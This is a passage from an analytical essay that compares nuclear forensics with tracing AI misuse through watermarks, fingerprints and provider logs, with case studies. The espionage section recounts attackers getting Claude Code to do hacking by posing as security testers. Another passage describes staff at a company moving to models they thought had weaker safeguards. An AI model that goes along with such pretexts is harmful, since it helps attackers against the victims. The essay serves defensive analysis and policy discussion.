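tokens, where h is the average unpredictability of a token. Squaring the number of users therefore doubles the text required. Marks like the green list, which do alter the distribution, follow a different formula that also grows with ln N. In a simulation of such a mark, going from 64 users to 4,096 doubled the text needed to name the user and left the text needed for detection unchanged. With 4,096 users and texts of 1,400 tokens, the test detected the mark 99 percent of the time but named the right user only 28 percent of the time.

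Li and colleagues also tested a green-list watermark on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Detection became nearly certain at about 28 tokens, whatever the number of users. Identifying the right user half the time took 16 tokens with 256 users and 61 tokens with about 268 million. The 16-token figure can't be compared directly with the 28 tokens for detection, because it allows the test to be wrong half the time, which is too often to justify accusing a customer.

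Short texts are also harder to trace because another user's key might have produced the same words. To keep the chance of naming any particular innocent user below δ/N, the decoder that Li and colleagues analyse names a user only if the model's probability of writing that exact text is also below δ/N. With a million users (N) and δ set at 1 percent, the text must be less likely than one in 100 million, so a stock phrase would never qualify. The guarantee also assumes that nobody has edited the text, and it is still unknown how much text an edit-resistant version would need.

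Images have more room for a watermark. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-Based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, gave each user a string of bits and attributed each picture to the user whose string best matched the one extracted from it. The attribution was nearly always correct for unaltered pictures, even with 100 million users, and it stayed accurate after ordinary JPEG compression. However, the method was no more robust than the underlying watermark, and an attacker with access to the decoder can defeat the watermarks they used.

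### Marks that pass into other models

Watermarks can also help trace distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls a watermark "radioactive" if it leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on marked text. The trace arises because the new model learns the old one's slight preference for certain tokens after certain others. It is usually too faint for the ordinary watermark test to detect in the new model's replies. If testers have the weights, they can instead feed marked text through the suspect model and check how often it predicts the tokens the watermark favors.

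The experiment used 100,000 question-and-answer pairs written by a version of Meta's Llama 2. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures in which 0 to 100 percent of the pairs were watermarked. The table gives the smallest watermarked share they tested that was clearly detectable. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the suspect model had never trained on watermarked text.

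| What the tester knows | With the suspect's weights | With its replies only |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs that the suspect's developer obtained | 1% (p < 10⁻³⁰) | 1% (p < 10⁻¹⁰) |
| Nothing about the suspect's training data | 5% (p < 10⁻⁵) | About 10% (p < 10⁻⁵) |

A provider that keeps records of what it sent each customer has a much more sensitive test than one that relies on the watermark alone.

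The trace weakens with further training but doesn't necessarily disappear. After a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text, a typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. The design of the watermark matters more. When the green list depended on only the preceding token, the test on replies gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ for a model trained entirely on marked text. When it depended on the four preceding tokens, the trace almost vanished, with a p-value of about 0.04.

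These tests can also produce what looks like overwhelming evidence against an innocent developer. A model that repeats phrases from a marked prompt also repeats the green tokens in them, and a careless tester may count those as evidence that the model was trained on marked text. Before Sander and colleagues excluded such repetitions, their test on replies gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never been trained on marked text. After the repetitions were removed, the average p-value was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models.

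*A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (2025) develops tests for models that inherit a watermark completely or only in part. Partial inheritance is probably the more realistic case, since developers mix training data from many sources. A positive result shows that a model trained on marked text, but not that the developer meant to copy anyone. Marked text can end up in training data by accident, for example when people hired to write examples paste in a chatbot's answers.

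### Fingerprints

Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so its developers cannot rely on users to leave a watermark switched on. Fingerprinting does not need users' cooperation. Some fingerprinting tests examine a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and others examine only its behaviour.

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on Nemotron, a family of models from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. Nemotron suits this test because NVIDIA documents which of the models started from the weights of Qwen, a Chinese family made by Alibaba, which from Meta's Llama, and which from NVIDIA's own weights. For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many belonged to the Qwen family. Cisco, a network equipment company, compared weights and took the 15 nearest of 184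 models. VAIL, its partner, compared the scores that models give to possible next tokens and took the 100 nearest of 1,159.

| Starting point of the Nemotron models | Average Qwen share by weights (range) | Average Qwen share by behaviour (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0% (0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| *Qwen's share of the catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

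Both methods put the three groups in the expected order, so some signs of ancestry survived NVIDIA's further training. But by weights, the Qwen-based models and those built on NVIDIA's own weights both range from 7 to 33 percent, so an investigator could not use this measure to tell which group a single unknown model belonged to. Comparing two models directly may work better, but the study doesn't report a false-match rate, the share of wrong candidates that a test identifies as the source.

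Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of ancestry. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to write training data, which might explain why even NVIDIA models built on the company's own weights behave somewhat like Qwen. Chang and colleagues could not rule out other explanations, such as differences between the two catalogues. They treat similarity as a reason to investigate. They require documents, a check of the weights or an authoritative outside analysis before they call one model the descendant of another.

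*Achieving Zen*, by Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) at the Georgia Institute of Technology, presents a tool called ZEN. It recovers a model's weights, its structure and the code that runs it from a snapshot of a running computer's memory, then compares them with a reference library of known base models. In one example, the weights and structure of a drone's vision system had a similarity of 0.82 to YOLOv5, an open image-recognition model. Including the code raised the score to 0.94.

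ZEN identified the right base model for all 21 models in the evaluation, even when someone had customised as much as 83.3 percent of the original. With so few cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 13 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, assuming the cases were a random sample.

ZEN needs an intact copy of a machine's memory, so an investigator must have access to the machine before ZEN can trace what Georgia Tech's announcement calls "black-box" commercial systems. It also assumes that the system uses common software and that no special hardware encrypts the memory. It would suit a captured drone or a seized server much better than a chatbot on a foreign company's computers.

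Tests that use only a model's text have the least evidence. Fine-tuning changes a model's subject matter and style, which can hide the base model's patterns. In the 2022 contest, four teams recognised a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews, but none recognised one fine-tuned on medical papers about COVID-19. The contest's settings made the text unusually random, so a modern test under better conditions might do well. But the two results show that accuracy depends on the fine-tuning data, so a single accuracy figure for fine-tuned models can mislead.

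### Records and marking laws

The most direct way to find out who generated a text is to look it up in the provider's logs. Song and Shahabi (2025) imagine a complete log of every prompt a provider received and every response it gave in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*. They treat this log as the ground truth for attribution and the watermark as a practical substitute. A provider with good logs can connect a response to an account, a time and a payment method, which no fingerprint can do. Police would still have to find out who was behind the account, since criminals steal accounts and open them under false names. And if someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no log to search.

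Investigators from outside the company may not get the logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, give the example of an AI financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can check whether someone tampered with the training data. The firm that deployed the assistant can examine its prompts, logs and stored documents. A regulator who has only the harmful replies must infer the cause from them and will reach a less certain conclusion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun find no standard procedure for getting evidence from providers. They also warn that a provider may update a model without announcing it, after which nobody outside can reproduce the model's earlier behaviour.

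Signed metadata travels with a file instead of staying with the provider. The software that makes an image attaches a record of the tool and the date, and the provider signs the record cryptographically so that later changes to it can be detected. The signature identifies the provider, but the record usually contains no information about the user.

*Reject and Report* (2026) explains that Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark outputs in a machine-readable format so that others can detect them as artificial. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, which is also the date Anthropic gave for marking new Claude models. A 2025 amendment set the same date for California's AI Transparency Act. The California law covers images, video and audio from large providers, but not text. These providers must embed a hidden disclosure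 that names the company and the system, and must offer the public a free tool to read it. The tool may not reveal personal information about whoever made the content. Both laws are meant to help people recognise AI-generated material, and neither requires a mark that would lead an investigator to the user.

Marks of every kind can be lost, so a missing mark doesn't show that a person made the content. Some marks can also be forged, which could point investigators to an innocent company or user. A public detector helps people check an image for a watermark, but Ko and Kim (2026) warn in *PP-Mark* that existing image watermarks become vulnerable to forgery once their detectors are public.

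## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

### The number of suspects

A nuclear forensics laboratory has few possible sources to consider. In 2008 only about 40 countries had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, so even an imperfect test could leave a single suspect. There are thousands of AI models, so an equally imperfect test would leave many more suspects.

Suppose a test always flags the true source and has a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000. If there are N equally likely candidates, the chance that a flagged one is the true source is

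1/(1 + (N − 1)/1,000)

| Candidates | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|
| 40 | 96% |
| 359 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

With a million candidate models, the test flags the right one and about a thousand wrong ones. To be as reliable as it is with 40 candidates, it would need a false-match rate of about 1 in 26 million.

The two middle rows use figures from *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024). The paper starts with 359 language models and 112 datasets from a Stanford catalogue, and assumes that someone could fine-tune each open model on any one of the datasets. This gives over 30,000 hypothetical candidates, a number that doubled about every six months between 2019 and 2025. Allowing up to three datasets per model raises the number to nearly 10 million.

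Cebrian and colleagues also prove that tracing can fail with only two candidate models. In their example, both models can write any string of x's, but one writes strings of odd length half the time and the other does so five times in six. The investigator sees an endless series that includes every possible string at least once, in an order chosen by an adversary. The adversary can list the strings from shortest to longest, which gives the same series whichever model is the source, so no method can guarantee the right answer.

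Cebrian and colleagues describe attribution in realistic settings as "provably impossible, even with unlimited data", which is a stronger claim than their proof supports. In the proof, the adversary prevents attribution by hiding how often each model writes each string. An investigator with an unselected sample of 100 strings would expect about 50 odd ones if one model wrote them and 83 if the other did, and would almost never confuse the two. They acknowledge that random samples could reveal such differences. The theorem is most relevant to a propagandist who generates many drafts and chooses which to post, and much less relevant when investigators hold thousands of unselected replies.

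The growth in candidates is also less of an obstacle than it looks. Nearly 99 percent of the 30,000 are hypothetical fine-tuned versions of the 359 catalogued models, and most models that people actually run descend from a few base models. Finding the base model therefore means searching far fewer candidates, provided the test still recognises it after fine-tuning. But knowing the base model identifies only the company that released it, not whoever adapted it.

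Other evidence can narrow the field further. If one of a million candidates is the source and each test has a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, a candidate that passes two independent tests has a 50 percent chance of being the source. Passing a third independent test raises the chance to 99.9 percent. Two fingerprint tests are unlikely to be independent, because related models share many traits, so an account record or a seized server would add more than a second fingerprint test.

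Computing time is a weaker objection. By Cebrian and colleagues' optimistic estimate, a leading supercomputer could compare one text of 100,000 tokens with every known model in 1.3 seconds. Their 200-year figure is for checking everything that Americans generate in a year, which no investigation would need to do. A bigger problem is that outsiders don't have the weights of closed models.

### Copies and custody

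A careful inventory can reveal a theft of uranium because some of the material is missing, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. The copy can serve any number of users and be copied again, so police who seize one copy cannot know whether others remain.

Nuclear custody is worse in practice than this suggests. Some Russian sites had no computerised inventory in the 1990s, and investigators of the Rousse, Paris and Chisinau seizures never learned whether a larger cache existed. Copying a large model can also leave signs. At one byte per parameter, a model with 750 billion parameters is about 750 gigabytes, and a transfer of that size may show up in network records. But the custodian has to be watching for it, and a patient thief could send the file in small pieces.

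An open-weight model has no custodian who could notice a loss, since anyone may download it. With a hosted model, criminals can steal access instead of weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, who stole a company's API key (a credential that lets software query a model) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

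When someone steals an API key, its owner can still use it, but the thief's requests appear in the provider's records. *FALC*, a guide to evidence from AI systems (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), notes that unusual usage and billing records can be an early sign of misuse. They may also be the only evidence when investigators cannot access the model. These records are the closest thing in AI to a nuclear inventory, although they track use of the model rather than its weights.

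### Marks that last

A smuggler can repackage uranium but cannot easily change its isotopes. Watermarks, signed metadata and account logs exist only if a developer chooses to create them, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out.

Model fingerprints are the best reply to this objection because nobody has to plant them. However, fine-tuning can hide the traits that a fingerprint test relies on. Casting or an explosion can also destroy some nuclear signatures, but fine-tuning a model is far easier than altering isotope ratios.

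Staeves and colleagues compared the questions an investigator might ask with the methods now available. Established methods can recover what a user typed and what actions an AI system took. Investigators need new techniques to work out whether a model is stolen or which input caused a particular action. Staeves and colleagues advise them to begin with documents, audit results and version histories, and often to treat the model itself as a last resort. In nuclear forensics, by contrast, the material is the main evidence.

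To investigators, a skilled cyberattack on many victims long suggested a government or another well-funded group. Anthropic reports that lone criminals now run such campaigns with AI, so skill is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible.

### When a developer is to blame

A state whose stolen uranium ends up in a bomb may be innocent, which complicates nuclear deterrence. In AI, the source is usually innocent, because the developer makes a general-purpose product and the culprit is typically one of its many users. Punishing the developer for every misuse would be like punishing a state for every theft of its uranium.

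Some proposals for nuclear deterrence would also hold states responsible for negligence, and a company that hosts its own model can resemble a negligent state. The company decides who gets an account, and it can monitor requests and cut users off. If it ignores clear warnings or omits precautions that its competitors take, it bears some responsibility for what follows. It should not have to catch all misuse, because attackers can divide a crime into requests that each look harmless.

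A practical way to judge a developer's safeguards is to compare them with its competitors'. According to Anthropic, employees of the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tried to extract hacking skills from its Fable model, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. This is Anthropic's own account, and it concerns both its product and a competitor's. But it suggests that a developer with unusually weak safeguards may attract people who want to misuse its models.

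The developer of an open-weight model cannot ban users after release, so any blame has to rest on the decision to release it. That blame depends on what the tests showed, which misuses were foreseeable, and whether the developer took reasonable precautions. Releasing the model is more like approving an export than failing to guard a warehouse. In the developer's defence, the same release also helps researchers and defenders, and someone else may have removed the safeguards. A company that removes the safeguards and offers the altered model to the public becomes a custodian itself.

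Technical tracing does little to show that a company was negligent. The evidence would be risk assessments, test results and internal warnings, which investigators can obtain from the company by ordinary legal means.

### The Biden robocall

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Cebrian and colleagues recount that analysts at Pindrop, a voice-security company, and at the University of California, Berkeley, traced patterns in the recording's sound to ElevenLabs, which sells voice-cloning software. ElevenLabs would not comment on specific incidents.

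Technical tracing succeeded quickly here, but conditions suited it, since few companies sold convincing voice cloning and the analysts had a recording to study. It identified only the tool, which had many customers. The publicly known route to the culprit was more traditional. State investigators used telephone records to trace the calls to a company in Texas. The man who had made the recording then told NBC News that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired him, and Kramer admitted he was behind the calls.

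The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million under a law against falsifying caller identification. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. The fine concerned the telephone number shown to voters, and the government could have imposed it without knowing which software made the voice.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. They told Claude they worked for security firms testing clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps.

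Provider records were the main evidence of how the attackers used Claude. At its peak the activity involved thousands of requests, with several operations per second, faster than a person could type. Over ten days Anthropic mapped the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude, not what they did with other models.

Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report did not explain why. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and the targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for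 a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

The working hours are weak evidence, since they would fit many people in the same time zone and an impostor could copy them. The overlap with earlier groups is potentially much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot check it. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the attackers' tools or the computers they used. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can use these indicators to see whether the same campaign has hit them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared such indicators privately with some companies and research laboratories.

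Jen Easterly, a former head of America's cybersecurity agency, welcomed the disclosure but wanted to know how often people had intervened and how reliable Claude's work was. MITRE, which catalogues cyberattacks, describes the group more cautiously as "likely China nexus". As with the Mayak claim, which relied on a classified library, an organisation drew its conclusion from private evidence, and the public has to take it largely on trust.

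The attackers lost their accounts, but Anthropic reported no arrests or charges. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suspected that they had wanted to be seen, since a Chinese state group could have built its own system instead of using a closely monitored American one. If she is right, the prospect of attribution attracted them. The exposure also did not stop others from using the method. By September 2026, Anthropic had found it among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals.

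### The distillation accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies had allegedly bought access through resellers because Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China.

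The evidence again came from the provider's records, not from watermarks in the suspects' models. Anthropic cited IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent coordinated traffic. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff, and the timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted that company's product plans. This evidence is more specific than what was made public in the espionage case, although Anthropic described the records without publishing them.

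It is also a commercial competitor of the companies it accused. OpenAI has given the accusations some support, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. Separating such traffic from ordinary use is still difficult. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, compared it to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" in an interview with the Associated Press (2026).

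None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. In April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called a similar White House accusation against entities in China "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

The accused companies do not seem to have stopped. The table compares Anthropic's February figures with those it published in September.

| Company | February report | September report |
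|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total, but a resale service run through a shell company |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |

The figures do not measure growth precisely, because they cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at detecting campaigns. But if Anthropic's attributions are right, being named in public did not deter DeepSeek or Moonshot.

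The US government has been slow to punish the companies responsible. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that on 22 April a House committee advanced a bill to list those companies and authorise sanctions. The White House issued a memorandum the next day, but according to The Next Web it announced no sanctions. In July, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale. So would additions to the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology.

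Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that the government had already held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List to avoid friction with Beijing, although an official panel had approved the listing. The proposed listing was based on DeepSeek's alleged help to China's military and intelligence services, not on distillation, according to Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*. CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, noted that by October the government had listed no Chinese model company over distillation. In November it listed a Singapore unit of Alibaba, but Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, links that decision to a dispute over restricted chips, which Alibaba denies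 diverting.

The legal basis for punishment is also less clear than for nuclear smuggling. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) points out that distillation itself is not illegal. Anthropic's complaint is about fraud, stolen credentials and broken terms of service.

Technical barriers seem to have had more effect than accusations. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that, according to a person familiar with Z.ai's plans, better safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model. This is one anonymous account, and Reuters found Chinese organisations adopting increasingly sophisticated ways to use American models' output. Still, tracing contributed to these barriers, because Anthropic used it to identify which accounts to ban and which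 patterns to block.

### Open models and resold access

In the espionage and distillation cases, investigators could work from a provider's records, but other attackers may leave no useful records. Anthropic reports that anyone can download software that reproduces much of the automation used in the espionage campaign. An attacker could pair this software with an open model, or with access to a closed model bought from an illicit reseller. Anthropic expects more attackers, from individuals to organised groups, to adopt such tools.

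When someone runs an open model, its developer has no record of the use. When someone buys resold access, the developer's record is under the reseller's account, mixed with the records of other customers. Anthropic found one network running over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with new accounts replacing those Anthropic banned. Victims' computers and networks may still hold evidence, but identifying the model would rarely help investigators find the attacker.

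Resellers may be easier to deter than their customers. They have to advertise, take payments and keep a service running, so an undercover buyer could approach them much as police approached the uranium sellers in Chisinau. Anthropic already tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning each account separately. A provider can close the accounts it finds, but prosecuting a reseller abroad would require help from the government there.
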